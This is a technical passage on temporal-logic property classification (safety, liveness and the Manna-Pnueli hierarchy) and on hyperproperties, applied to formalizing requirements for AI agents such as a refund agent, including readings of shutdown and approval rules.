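The liveness automaton is this easy to build because the original has exactly one move for each event. A Büchi automaton may have several moves for the same event, which makes it harder to build an automaton for the runs it rejects. Such an automaton always exists, however, so if a Büchi automaton recognizes a property, Büchi automata also recognize its safety and liveness parts.

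### Other proofs and wider settings

Amjad and colleagues reached the theorem in 2026 from the opposite direction, by asking what one can confirm from a finite log. The *guarantee kernel* of a property P is the set of runs in P that have a prefix whose every continuation is in P. It is the largest guarantee property inside P. They call the rest of P a *morbidity* property, the complement of a liveness property, because every log has a continuation that violates it. If all continuations of some log were in the rest, they would all be in P, and so would belong to the kernel instead.

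Every property is therefore the union of a guarantee property and a morbidity property. Applying this to the complement of P and taking complements again gives P as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the refund requirement, the complement of P contains the runs with an unapproved payment, which can be confirmed from a log, and the runs with neither a payment nor an approval, which cannot. Taking complements gives the same split as before, (¬pay) W approve and F (pay ∨ approve). Amjad and colleagues checked this alternative proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

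*Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Gumm, 1993) showed that the theorem does not need a topology. A map that assigns each property a summary is enough, provided the summary of a union is the union of the summaries. The closure of P is then the largest property with the same summary as P. If the summary of a property is the set of all its prefixes, this gives the 1985 theorem.

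Gumm also tried a coarser summary, the set of all pairs of successive states. Under this summary, a "safety" property is one that a list of forbidden steps can define, and its counterpart, a "progress" property, permits every possible step. Every property is again the intersection of a safety property and a progress property, but the classification now depends heavily on what a state records. In a log that records only events, "never pay before approval" is a progress property, because any event may follow any other once approval has been given. If the state also records whether approval has been given, the rule forbids certain steps and is a safety property again.

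Gumm's theorem assumes closure under infinite unions. The properties that Büchi automata recognize are not closed under infinite unions, so the theorem cannot show that both parts of such a property are recognizable too. Manolios and Trefler removed this assumption. Their version applies to any *modular complemented lattice*, a structure whose operations resemble intersection, union and complement, and it covers the automaton construction as a special case. *Higher-Dimensional Automata in Geometric Logic* (2026) extends the decomposition to models of concurrency, *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) gives safety and liveness a topological form for probabilistic systems, and *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) adapts the safety closure to numerical scores.

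Manolios and Trefler wanted the more general theorem for branching time, where a property is a set of infinite trees and each tree shows all the possible futures. An unfinished tree may stop at some finite depth on every branch, or it may have some branches that are cut short and others that are already infinite. Each form gives a different closure, and so different kinds of safety and liveness. *Universally safe* properties ensure that nothing bad happens in any future, and *existentially safe* ones ensure at least one future in which nothing bad happens. A property is *universally live* if every tree of finite depth has an extension that satisfies it, and *existentially live* if every unfinished tree has one.

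Three of the four ways to pair a kind of safety with a kind of liveness can express every property; pairing universal safety with existential liveness cannot. The counterexample is "in every future, the agent eventually replies". A tree of finite depth can still be extended so that every branch contains a reply, so the only universally safe property that contains this requirement is the trivial one that all trees satisfy. The requirement would then have to be existentially live by itself. It is not, because an unfinished tree may already have an infinite branch on which the agent only waits, and extending the other branches cannot add a reply to that one.

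## The safety–progress hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

"The agent replies at least once" (F reply), "the agent replies again and again" (G F reply) and "from some point on, the agent only waits" (F G wait) are all liveness properties under Alpern and Schneider's definition. F reply is permanently satisfied after one reply, but no finite log can show whether G F reply or F G wait holds, since the agent could always stop replying or start again. G F reply requires infinitely many replies, whereas F G wait allows only finitely many events other than waits.

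Manna and Pnueli therefore kept the safety class as it was and added five classes for other properties. They saw the classification partly as a checklist for specification writers, who can go through the classes and ask whether the system needs a requirement of each kind. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had introduced the hierarchy in 1985, after Landweber (1969) and Wagner (1979) found a very similar one for automata. *The Safety-Progress Classification* (Chang, Manna and Pnueli, 1993) presents the safety–progress hierarchy under the name that most later work uses.

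### Four operators on sets of logs

Finite logs are easier to understand than infinite runs, so Manna and Pnueli build properties of runs out of sets of logs. Let Φ be any set of nonempty finite logs. Four operators turn it into four properties:

- A(Φ) contains the runs whose prefixes are *all* in Φ. A property of this form is a *safety* property.
- E(Φ) contains the runs with *at least one* prefix in Φ. A property of this form is a *guarantee* property.
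- R(Φ) contains the runs with *infinitely many* prefixes in Φ. A property of this form is a *response* property.
- P(Φ) contains the runs with *all but finitely many* prefixes in Φ. A property of this form is a *persistence* property.

R and P stand for "recurrently" and "persistently". In 1990, Manna and Pnueli called the response class "recurrence" and apologized for changing the names so often. Manna's *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (2009) uses "response".

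If Φ is the set of logs that end in a reply, then A(Φ) is G reply, E(Φ) is F reply, R(Φ) is G F reply and P(Φ) is F G reply. If Φ is the set of logs with no unapproved payments, then A(Φ) is "never pay before approval".

The requirement that every request eventually gets a reply, G (request → F reply), needs a less obvious set. Let Φ contain the finite logs in which no request is awaiting a reply. If the agent answers every request, infinitely many prefixes of its log are in Φ. If it never answers some request, no prefix containing that request is in Φ. The requirement is therefore R(Φ), a response property.

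The first operator, A, gives the same safety properties as the bad-prefix definition. If a prefix is not in Φ, no continuation of it is in A(Φ), so it is a bad prefix. Conversely, if every violation of a property P has a bad prefix, then P equals A(Φ), where Φ is the set of all prefixes of runs in P.

In temporal logic, a formula p that refers only to the present and the past defines the set of logs for which p is true at the last event. The four operators then become G p, F p, G F p and F G p.

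### Obligation and reactivity

Some requirements combine the basic kinds. An *obligation* property is a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties, and a *reactivity* property is a Boolean combination of response and persistence properties. A Boolean combination is built from other properties with a finite number of uses of "and", "or" and "not".

The name "obligation" comes from requirements of the form "if this ever happens, that must happen too". An example is

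F request → F (reply ∧ O request)

which means that if a request ever comes, at least one reply follows it. An equivalent form is (G ¬request) ∨ F (reply ∧ O request), the union of a safety property and a guarantee property. The agent can meet this requirement by answering once and ignoring every later customer, which G (request → F reply) does not allow.

A typical reactivity property is G F request → G F reply, meaning that if requests never stop coming, replies never stop either. An agent that ignores a thousand requests satisfies it as long as the requests eventually end. Manna and Pnueli caution that a system can't wait to see whether the requests will go on forever. A sensible implementation tries to answer all of them, and the requirement allows finitely many failures.

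Fairness conditions illustrate the difference between response and reactivity. *Weak fairness* requires that a step that stays possible from some point on happen infinitely often. It is a response property because it is equivalent to requiring that, infinitely often, the step either happens or is impossible. *Strong fairness* is a reactivity property. It requires that a step that is possible infinitely often also happen infinitely often, even if it becomes impossible in between.

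The table gives four descriptions and an example of each class. In the formulas, p and q refer only to the present and the past, and ⋀ joins finitely many conditions with "and".

| Class | Canonical formula | Kind of set | Deterministic automaton | Refund-agent requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | closed | never moves from a bad state to a good one | never pay before approval |
| Guarantee | F p | open | never moves from a good state to a bad one | eventually reply |
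| Obligation | ⋀ (G pᵢ ∨ F qᵢ) | Boolean combination of closed and open sets | switches between good and bad states a bounded number of times | if a request ever comes, at least one reply follows |
| Response | G F p | G-delta | accepts if it visits good states infinitely often | every request eventually gets a reply |
| Persistence | F G p | F-sigma | accepts if it stays in good states from some point on | payments eventually stop for good |
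| Reactivity | ⋀ (G F pᵢ ∨ F G qᵢ) | Boolean combination of G-delta and F-sigma sets | has several pairs of state sets; for each pair, it must visit one set infinitely often or eventually stay in the other | if requests never stop, replies never stop |

A formula belongs to a class if it is equivalent to a canonical formula of that class. For example, (¬pay) W approve is a safety formula because it is equivalent to G (pay → O approve).

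A *G-delta* set is the intersection of a countable sequence of open sets. For each number k, "at least k replies" is an open set, because a finite log can confirm it. The intersection of these sets is "infinitely many replies". An *F-sigma* set is the union of a countable sequence of closed sets. For each n, "no payment after event n" is closed, and the union of these sets is "payments eventually stop". The *Borel hierarchy* ranks sets by how many steps of countable union or intersection it takes to build them. Open and closed sets form its first level, and G-delta and F-sigma sets form its second. Manna and Pnueli describe their classes as the lower two and a half levels of this hierarchy.

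The automata have finitely many states and exactly one move for each event. For the first three classes, the automaton accepts a run that eventually stays in good states. The current state shows whether the requirement holds for the events so far. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011) illustrate this in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* with the requirement "either p is always true or q is eventually true". While p has held at every step, the requirement is "currently" true. If p then fails before q has occurred, the requirement is "currently" false, and a later q makes it permanently true. The automaton for this requirement therefore moves from good states to bad states and back at most once.

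### Dualities, closure and inclusions

A run fails to have all its prefixes in Φ exactly when at least one prefix is outside Φ. The complement of a safety property is therefore a guarantee property, and the reverse holds too. In the same way, a run fails to have infinitely many prefixes in Φ exactly when all but finitely many are outside it, so response and persistence are complements of each other:

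¬G p = F ¬p  ¬G F p = F G ¬p

All six classes are closed under finite union and intersection. Obligation and reactivity are also closed under complement, but the four basic classes are not.

Closure under intersection is least obvious for response properties. Suppose the agent must both pay infinitely often and reply infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli combine these demands by using the logs that end in a reply and contain a payment since the previous reply. A run has infinitely many such prefixes exactly when it meets both demands. Intersecting the set of logs that end in a payment with the set of logs that end in a reply would not work, because no log belongs to both.

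The classes are nested, with the smaller ones on the left:

safety, guarantee ⊂ obligation ⊂ response, persistence ⊂ reactivity

A guarantee property such as F reply is also both a response property and a persistence property. Once a reply has happened, O reply ("a reply has happened") stays true at every later position, so F reply is equivalent to both G F (O reply) and F G (O reply). Safety properties also belong to both classes, because p is always true exactly when "every event so far has satisfied p" is true infinitely often or, equivalently, from some point on. Response and persistence are each closed under finite union and intersection, so both contain every obligation property.

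The inclusions are strict. A standard example is the property "infinitely many b" over two events, a and b, where b could be a reply and a anything else.

**"Infinitely many b" is not a safety property.** A safety property equals its safety closure, but this property is smaller than its closure. Every finite sequence of a's and b's can continue with b forever, so the closure contains all runs, including a, a, a, …, which has no b.

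It is not a guarantee property either, because any finite sequence could continue with a forever.

The property "infinitely many b" is not a persistence property, and so not an obligation property. Suppose it were equal to P(Φ) for some set Φ. Adding endless a's to any finite sequence violates the property, so infinitely many of the resulting prefixes would be outside Φ. We can therefore build a run by adding a's until the log is outside Φ, then adding one b, and repeating this forever. This run contains infinitely many b's, but infinitely many of its prefixes are outside Φ, which contradicts the assumption. By duality, "only finitely many b" is a persistence property but not a response property.

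Some properties are in both of the lowest classes, safety and guarantee. Manna's examples are conditions on the first few states, such as X reply, which is either satisfied or violated after two events.

### Loops, and why obligation is the overlap

A finite automaton that reads an infinite run must eventually circulate through some set of states forever. Call such a set a *loop*, and call it accepting if the automaton accepts a run that visits exactly those states infinitely often. Manna and Pnueli, using Wagner's results, give the following tests for a deterministic automaton, in which only loops that some run can reach count:

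- The property is a response property if and only if every loop that contains an accepting loop is itself accepting.
- It is a persistence property if and only if every loop inside an accepting loop is itself accepting.

The response test works because a run can repeat the smaller, accepting loop until it has another prefix in Φ, then traverse the whole larger loop once, and continue this way forever. Such a run visits the whole larger loop infinitely often and has infinitely many prefixes in Φ, so the automaton must accept it. The persistence test follows by duality.

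Two states are enough for G (request → F reply). The automaton is in *clear* when no request is waiting and in *pending* when one is. A run can eventually stay in *clear*, stay in *pending*, or keep alternating between them, and it is rejected only if it stays in *pending* forever. The only loop larger than *clear* contains both states and is also accepting, so the formula expresses a response property. It does not express a persistence property, because this larger loop also contains the rejecting loop *pending*.

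The two tests together explain why a property is an obligation property exactly when it is both a response and a persistence property. Every obligation property is both, because the obligation class is contained in the other two. Conversely, suppose an automaton passes both tests, and take two loops between which a run can travel in both directions. The two loops and the routes between them form a larger loop. If either of the two is accepting, the larger loop is accepting by the response test, and the other is then accepting by the persistence test. Loops that can reach each other are therefore all accepting or all rejecting. A run that leaves such a group of loops can never return, so it can switch between accepting and rejecting groups only a bounded number of times, and the property is therefore an obligation property.

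Researchers call an automaton with this structure *weak*. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) note in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* that a run of a weak automaton visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when it stays among them from some point on. The response and persistence conditions therefore coincide.

Manna and Pnueli state the overlap result without restricting it to finite automata, but it fails for some properties that finite automata cannot recognize. Suppose a run must begin with some number n of waits, then a request, and the number of replies after that, counted only up to n, must be odd. On each run the provisional verdict changes at most n times, so it settles, which makes the property both a response and a persistence property. But no single bound on the number of changes works for every n, so the property is not a finite Boolean combination of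 safety and guarantee properties, which always has such a bound.

### Levels inside obligation and reactivity

Canonical formulas can be ranked further by how many conditions they join with "and". A *simple* obligation has one condition, G p ∨ F q. Each additional condition allowed makes more properties expressible, and there is no highest level.

For example, a shop may require that if a request ever comes, an approval follows it, and that if a payment is ever made, a reply follows it:

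(F request → F (approve ∧ O request)) ∧ (F pay → F (reply ∧ O pay))

No single formula G p ∨ F q is equivalent to this requirement. Suppose one were. The run "request, wait, wait, …" violates the requirement, so some prefix of it already breaks G p. If that prefix continues with an approval and endless waits, the requirement holds, so F q must hold, and some finite prefix of the new run must already guarantee it. But that prefix could continue with a payment and then endless waits, which violates the requirement even though F q still holds.

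Reactivity has an infinite ranking of the same kind, starting from the *simple* form G F p ∨ F G q. Wagner's method finds a property's level from the longest chain of nested loops that alternate between rejecting and accepting. Manna and Pnueli point out that these levels matter little to someone writing a specification, because a specification is already a list of requirements joined by "and", each of which can be a simple reactivity property.

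The hierarchy can stop at reactivity because every formula of linear temporal logic is equivalent to a reactivity formula. Every property that finite automata on infinite runs can express is also in this class, including some that temporal logic cannot express, such as those that require counting modulo a number.

### How the hierarchy relates to safety and liveness

The safety class is the same in both classifications, but the other five classes do not divide up the liveness properties, because many of their members are not liveness properties. For example, (¬pay) U approve is a guarantee property, and the log "pay" refutes it. Similarly, "reply infinitely often and never pay before approval" is a response property that a single unapproved payment refutes.

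The set of all runs is the only property in both the safety and liveness classes, whereas the hierarchy is nested, so a response property may also be a safety property. Manna and Pnueli compare this to formal grammar, where a "context-free" language may also belong to the smaller class of regular languages unless it is called "strictly context-free".

Manna and Pnueli combine the two classifications by showing that any property in one of the five non-safety classes is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property in the same class as the original. In the decomposition theorem, the liveness part of a property Π consists of Π and all runs outside its safety closure. Those added runs form a guarantee property, since they are the complement of a safety property. Each of the five classes is closed under union with a guarantee property, so the liveness part is in the same class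 as Π.

For (¬pay) U approve, the liveness part is F (pay ∨ approve), which is again a guarantee property. For "reply infinitely often and never pay before approval", the liveness part is

(G F reply) ∨ F (pay ∧ ¬O approve)

which is again a response property.

Manna and Pnueli call the two classifications "in some sense" orthogonal because of this result. The qualification is needed because knowing that a property is a safety property nearly determines whether it is a liveness property, so the two classifications are not independent. The result does show that "guarantee", "response" and the other names describe how often something good must happen, whether or not the requirement also prohibits something. A shop can treat the prohibition separately and still know what kind of progress it has left to prove.

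### Finding the class of a formula

One way to classify a temporal-logic formula is to translate it into a deterministic automaton and apply the loop tests. A separate test for safety deletes every state from which acceptance is impossible, then checks whether all remaining loops are accepting. This procedure always gives an answer, but the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, growing like 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential.

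An easier way to classify a formula is to look at its shape after moving every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of an event name. The operators F and U are *strong*, because they require something to happen, G and W are *weak*, and X is neither. A formula whose temporal operators are all weak is a safety formula, and one whose operators are all strong is a guarantee formula. "And" and "or" can combine safety and guarantee formulas into an obligation formula. Weak operators applied to strong ones, as in G (request → F reply), give a response formula, and strong operators applied to weak ones, as in F G ¬pay, give a persistence formula.

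A formula's shape guarantees that it belongs to a particular class, but it may also belong to a smaller one. For example, (F G wait) ∨ (G F ¬wait) has the shape of a reactivity formula, but every run satisfies it, and the set of all runs is a safety property. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) states the exact relationship, which comes from earlier work by Chang, Manna and Pnueli. A property that temporal logic can express belongs to a class if and only if some formula of the matching shape expresses it.

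Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, identify obligations by the shape of the formula because software can recognize it immediately, whereas they call testing an arbitrary formula for membership in the obligation class "quite nontrivial". They added a fast translation from formulas of this shape to weak automata to Spot, a software library for temporal logic. Weak automata are also easier to work with because a program can reduce one to its smallest equivalent form in polynomial time, which is not true of deterministic Büchi automata in general.

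How often this helps depends on how many real specifications are obligations, and the counts differ. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found 40 obligations among the 55 formulas in a catalogue of specification patterns by Dwyer and colleagues, and 16 among 25 formulas that Somenzi and Bloem had gathered from the literature. De Giacomo and colleagues give 25 and 13 for the same two collections. Even the lower counts are about half of each collection. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found a smaller share in the Synthesis Competition's collection, with at least 262 obligations among 959 specifications.

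### Normal forms

The theorem that every formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula had little practical use for decades. Manna and Pnueli stated it without a proof, and the early procedures for rewriting a formula used automata and regular expressions as intermediate steps. The rewritten formula could be larger than any tower of exponentials of fixed height in the length of the original.

Esparza and colleagues rewrite the formula directly, with at most a single exponential increase in size. Their method splits the possible runs into cases. The formula F G (wait U reply) means that from some point on, another reply always comes, with only waits until it does. It nests a strong operator (U) inside a weak one (G) inside another strong one (F), which is one alternation too many for the reactivity shape.

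If a run has only finitely many replies, the formula is false, because "wait U reply" fails at every position after the last one. If it has infinitely many, another reply is always on its way, so "wait U reply" and "wait W reply" are true at the same positions. Combining the cases gives

F G (wait U reply) = (G F reply) ∧ F G (wait W reply)

The right-hand side is the intersection of a response property, which requires that the replies never stop, and a persistence property, which requires that eventually only waits come between them.

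The general method repeats this kind of case split for the problematic subformulas. The automata library Owl already implements the method, and the synthesis tool Strix uses it. Rewriting a formula as a reactivity formula does not necessarily reveal the smallest class that contains it. Esparza and colleagues describe an older method, based on automata, that does produce a formula at the lowest possible level but is much less efficient.

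Another recent approach avoids the problem by making the class visible from the start. De Giacomo and colleagues use the language LTLf+, which has notation for Manna and Pnueli's four operators. A user describes a set of finite logs in LTLf, the version of temporal logic for finite sequences, and puts one of four quantifiers in front: ∀ for all prefixes, ∃ for some prefix, ∀∃ for infinitely many, and ∃∀ for all but finitely many. Boolean combinations of these formulas express exactly the same properties as ordinary linear temporal logic. A specification that uses only ∀ and ∃ is an obligation, and every obligation expressible in temporal logic can be written this way. For these specifications, De Giacomo and colleagues could automatically construct an agent's strategy about as efficiently as for requirements on finite runs.

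## Which class common agent requirements fall into

People usually write an agent's requirements in ordinary language, but a requirement can't be classified until someone chooses a formula for it. The table classifies sixteen common requirements, using a natural reading of each. The last column gives a reading of similar wording that belongs to a different class.

The formulas add events such as *receipt* and *retry* to the refund agent's five. *Order* is an order to stop, *act* is any payment or reply, and *up* is true while the payment tool works.

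| Requirement | Formula | Class | Reading that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no forbidden tool call | G ¬forbidden | safety | Forbidden calls eventually stop: F G ¬forbidden (persistence) |
| Get approval before paying | G (pay → O approve) | safety | Approval must also come: (¬pay) U approve (guarantee) |
| Stay within budget | G (spent ≤ limit) | safety | The agent may overspend if it always gets back under the limit: G F (spent ≤ limit) (response) |
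| Send nothing out after reading a secret | G (send → ¬O read) | safety | Messages reveal nothing about the secret (not a property of single runs) |
| Never hold two conflicting commitments | G ¬conflict | safety | Every conflict eventually ends: G (conflict → F ¬conflict) (response) |
| Let no later customer go ahead twice | G (Ben has had at most one reply while Ann waits) | safety | Every customer eventually gets a reply (response) |
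| Finish the task | F done | guarantee | Never report success before finishing: G (report → O done) (safety) |
| Pay every refund on today's list | F pay₁ ∧ … ∧ F payₙ | guarantee | Pay only the refunds on the list (safety) |
| If money was moved, issue a receipt | F pay → F (receipt ∧ O pay) | obligation | A receipt follows every payment: G (pay → F receipt) (response) |
| If a fatal error occurs, alert a person | F error → F (alert ∧ O error) | obligation | The alert is the very next event: G (error → X alert) (safety) |
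| Answer every request | G (request → F reply) | response | If requests never stop, replies never stop: G F request → G F reply (reactivity) |
| Keep checking for fraud | G F check | response | Check before paying: G (pay → O check) (safety) |
| Stop after a stop order | G (order → F G ¬act) | persistence | Do nothing after the order: G (O order → ¬act) (safety) |
| Stop retrying at some point | F G ¬retry | persistence | Retry at most three times (safety) |
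| Settle on a stable plan | F G ¬replan | persistence | Never change an approved plan: G (replan → ¬O approve) (safety) |
| Keep serving as long as the tools keep working | G F up → G F reply | reactivity | The duty applies only if the tools eventually stop failing: F G up → G F reply (response) |

The rule about conflicting commitments comes from Foster (2026), *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. The queue rule adapts what Manna calls "1-bounded overtaking". While Ann waits for an answer, Ben may go ahead of her at most once. A log can show that an agent broke this rule, which makes it a useful substitute for "treat customers fairly". However, the rule does not guarantee Ann a reply, since an agent that answers nobody complies with it.

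The two readings of the last requirement differ in the same way as strong and weak fairness. Suppose the payment tool fails for an hour every night. It still works infinitely often, so under G F up → G F reply the agent must keep replying. Under F G up → G F reply, the agent could stop replying to customers after the first night without violating the requirement, because the tool never reaches a point after which it always works.

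The class of a receipt requirement depends on how many receipts the shop wants. As with replies, a single receipt is enough for F pay → F (receipt ∧ O pay), and even under G (pay → F receipt) one receipt can cover several payments. A formula that requires a separate receipt for each payment needs identifiers, so that receipt(x) follows pay(x) for every payment x. This is still a response property, even if the payments never end, because response properties are the G-delta sets and a countable intersection of G-delta sets is G-delta.

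Identifiers matter for safety rules too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check agents' tool calls against the written rules of "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. One of their examples is software that finds moving objects in video from a car. The rule is that certain intermediate results need validation before a later step uses them:

G (needs-validation(x) ∧ use(x) → O valid(x))

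In a recorded run, the agent estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to mark the moving objects, and validated only the final output. Each tool call looked normal, but the agent had used the estimate without validating it. If it had validated some other result earlier, a formula without the x would have accepted the run. Li and colleagues formalize three more rules for this software, all of which are also safety properties.

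### Three ambiguous sentences

Manna and Pnueli list five senses in which a system can "respond" to a stimulus, one for each class other than safety. The system may have to respond to a stimulus that occurs at the start (guarantee), at least once if a stimulus ever occurs (obligation), or after every stimulus (response). It may have to reach a lasting condition after a stimulus (persistence), or keep responding if the stimuli never stop (reactivity). Short instructions to agents are often ambiguous between these senses.

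Suppose the refund agent can delete customer records and is told to **"ask before deleting."** Most people would read this as a ban on deleting without having asked, G (delete → O ask), which is a safety property. An agent that never deletes anything complies without ever asking.

A developer might instead read the sentence as two steps to carry out in order. The formula is then (¬delete) U ask, a guarantee property, and the agent has to ask even if there is nothing to delete.

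The shop may want the agent to ask each time records become due for deletion. This requirement is G (due → F ask), a response property. It does not restrict deletion, so the shop would also need the ban. The two together are still a response property.

None of these formulas requires anyone's approval. A team that wants the agent to get permission before deleting, not just ask for it, needs G (delete → O approve). This is also a safety property, so changing a requirement's meaning does not always change its class.

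**"Keep trying until it works."** Suppose a payment fails because the bank's service is down. The sentence has at least four readings:

| Reading | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing but try until it works, however long that takes | try W success | safety |
| Do nothing but try until it works, and it must work eventually | try U success | guarantee |
| Keep coming back to it, perhaps after pauses, unless it works | (G F try) ∨ F success | response |
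| Endless attempts must lead to a success | G F try → F success | persistence |

The agent can comply with the safety and response readings on its own because it controls whether it tries. Satisfying try U success also depends on the bank, which controls whether the payment works. The persistence reading is closer to an assumption about the bank than to a duty of the agent, and an agent that gives up for good satisfies it.

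A shop might combine the safety reading, try W success, with the rule that retries eventually stop, F G ¬try. Together they imply that the payment eventually works, because an agent that gives up before a success violates the first and an agent that never gives up violates the second. If the bank's service never recovers, no agent can comply with both.

**"Shut down when told."** The strictest reading, G (O order → ¬act), is a safety property under which the agent takes no action after the order. It may be too strict for an agent that is halfway through a transfer, since finishing the transfer would violate it.

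Another reading uses a *halt* event, which the agent's software records when it shuts down. F order → F (halt ∧ O order) requires at least one shutdown after the first order and is an obligation property. If staff restart the agent after each shutdown, they need G (order → F halt), a response property that covers every order. Neither formula restricts what happens after the halt event, so a run in which the software recorded a halt and then kept paying refunds would satisfy both.

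The formula in the table, G (order → F G ¬act), is a persistence property. It requires that, after an order, all activity eventually end for good, with no limit on the delay.

The sentence could also mean "shut down *only* when told", written G (halt → O order). This is a safety property with nearly the opposite purpose. It forbids the agent from shutting down on its own, and an agent that ignores every order satisfies it.

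### A published catalogue, reclassified

The labels in papers about agents do not always match these classes. Dantas and colleagues define a "safety property" of a plan as any temporal-logic formula about the plan's actions and states, which would include F reply. Li and colleagues call their policies safety properties, although some require a later step, and their system checks for that step when the run ends. Both definitions apply to finite sequences, where every requirement can be decided once the log is complete, but they would be misleading for an agent that is still running.

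In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik list 30 requirements. Sixteen concern a *host agent*, which takes a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks, passes these to other agents and tools, and combines the results. The other fourteen concern the lifecycle of a single sub-task, from "created" through states such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed" to "completed", "error" or "canceled".

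Most of the formulas use branching-time logic, which puts A ("on every possible future") or E ("on some possible future") in front of each temporal operator. For example, "every user prompt eventually gets a response" is written AG (request → AF response). An agent satisfies this exactly when all its runs satisfy G (request → F response), so the formula expresses a property of single runs. The same translation works for every formula in the catalogue that uses only A.

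| Label in the catalogue | Host agent | Sub-task | Form on a single run | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | G (p → F q) | response |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | G (p → F q) | response |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | G (p → F q) | response |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | G (p → q), with q about the present or past, or G (p → X p) | safety |
| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 | G (p → X q) | safety |
| Reachability | 2 | 0 | none | not a property of single runs |

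The six labels thus reduce to fifteen response properties, thirteen safety properties and two claims about what is possible.

Allegrini and colleagues describe *completeness* as the guarantee that the system will find a valid plan if one exists. Their formula is weaker, requiring only that every request eventually lead to a plan or to a clarification of what the user wants, with no condition on whether a valid plan exists. It is also redundant, because two of the liveness entries together imply that every request leads to a plan. One requires every request to lead to a clear intent, and the other requires every clear intent to lead to a plan.

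The two *fairness* entries require every call to another agent or to a tool to receive a response eventually. Unlike the liveness entries, they can be met only by a response from outside the host agent, and Allegrini and colleagues accordingly describe fairness as an assumption that keeps the host agent from waiting forever. The label therefore describes the requirement's role in an argument, while its class depends on its form. One of the two entries is worded as requiring that calls to tools eventually "succeed", but an error message would satisfy its formula.

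The *transition constraints* can be safety properties even though they sound like demands for progress. One requires a sub-task scheduled for a retry to move to "dispatching" if the retry policy permits. Its formula uses "next" rather than "eventually", so two successive states are enough to refute it. A similarly worded liveness property requires a sub-task in "dispatching" to eventually reach "in progress", and no finite log can refute that.

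Several of the safety formulas need care with repeated states. One entry says that a sub-task may enter "completed" only from "in progress", and its formula is

G (state = completed → previous state = in progress)

If "previous state" means the state one step earlier, a sub-task that stays completed for two steps violates the formula. Under the usual convention for runs that end, every run that finishes in "completed" would then violate it. The formula works as intended if "previous state" means the last *different* state, or if it applies only when the sub-task enters the state.

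Manna and Pnueli meant their classes to serve as a checklist, which can help reveal gaps in the catalogue. As written, the catalogue's formulas include no guarantee, obligation, persistence or reactivity properties. That is not a fault in itself, but it suggests comparing the entries with requirements of those kinds, such as "stop after a stop order". The catalogue requires a canceled sub-task to stay canceled, but no entry requires a sub-task to become canceled after the user asks. The catalogue also allows the host agent to answer the user once it has *invoked* every sub-task, so the agent could report a refund as paid before the payment tool has returned a result.

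### Requirements that no set of runs expresses

An agent has a property P if all its runs are in P. Two facts follow from this definition:

- If an agent has P, so does any agent that can produce only some of the same runs.
- If several agents have P, so does an agent that can produce all of their runs.

These facts give a subset test and a pooling test, and a requirement is a property of single runs exactly when it passes both. To see that passing both is enough, let P contain every run of every agent that meets the requirement. An agent whose runs are exactly P meets it by the pooling test, so any agent whose runs all lie in P meets it by the subset test. No other agent meets it, because P contains all the runs of every agent that does.

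*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a way to express requirements that cannot be defined as a set of acceptable runs. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, each containing the possible runs of one acceptable agent. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains all subsets of P.

**Possibility.** "The agent can reply" fails the subset test because removing runs can make it false. If an agent replies on some runs and only waits on others, removing the runs with replies leaves an agent that cannot reply. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli gave a logic for such claims in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, with separate operators for what holds along some path and what holds along all paths.

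The newsletter Computer Things treats possibility as a third kind of requirement beside safety and liveness, and distinguishes "possible" from "always possible". This distinction matters for the reachability entries in the catalogue. One describes it as "always possible" to reach a state in which the host agent replies, but its formula, EF response, requires only that a reply be possible from the start. An agent could satisfy it and still enter a state from which it can never reply. The wording corresponds to AG EF response, which requires that a reply remain possible at every point on every run.

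A formula that uses only A can also make a claim about what is possible. Suppose an agent may change its plan once, at any time, or never. Every run satisfies F G ¬replan, because the agent always settles on a plan. But the agent does not satisfy AF AG ¬replan, which requires every run to reach a point after which no change is *possible*. On the run where the agent never changes its plan, a change remains possible at every step. AF AG ¬replan therefore fails the pooling test. An agent that never changes its plan satisfies it, and so does one that always changes its plan at step n, for any fixed n, but pooling all their runs gives the original agent, which does not satisfy it.

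Lamport argues in *Proving Possibility Properties* that proving possibility claims, such as that a user can press "q" and then see a "q" on the screen, helps check the model. To specify the system's behavior, it seems enough to prove that no "q" appears unless the user types one (safety) and that every typed "q" eventually appears (liveness). But if the user in a mathematical model of a cash machine can never press a button, the model is wrong, whatever else one can prove about it. Similarly, a model of the refund agent in which no customer can make a request would trivially satisfy "answer every request".

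**Comparisons between runs.** Suppose the shop requires that nothing Ann sees depend on Ben's card number. A log of one run isn't enough to tell whether the agent complies, because compliance depends on what Ann would have seen if Ben's number had been different.

*Non-interference* is a strict requirement of this kind. In the version that Clarkson and Schneider take from Goguen and Meseguer, every run must have a counterpart that omits the secret inputs but shows exactly the same events to people without access to secrets. The requirement fails the subset test because removing the counterpart leaves a run without one.

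Clarkson and Schneider give an example of how restricting a system can create a leak. A program nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit produces only some of the original program's runs, but it reveals the secret.

Another requirement, *observational determinism*, requires that any two runs that look alike to the public at the start continue to look alike. It fails the pooling test because an agent that approves every refund satisfies it, and so does one that refuses every refund, but an agent that may do either does not. "Decide refunds in the same way whatever the customer's name is" has a similar form, since it compares runs that differ only in the name.

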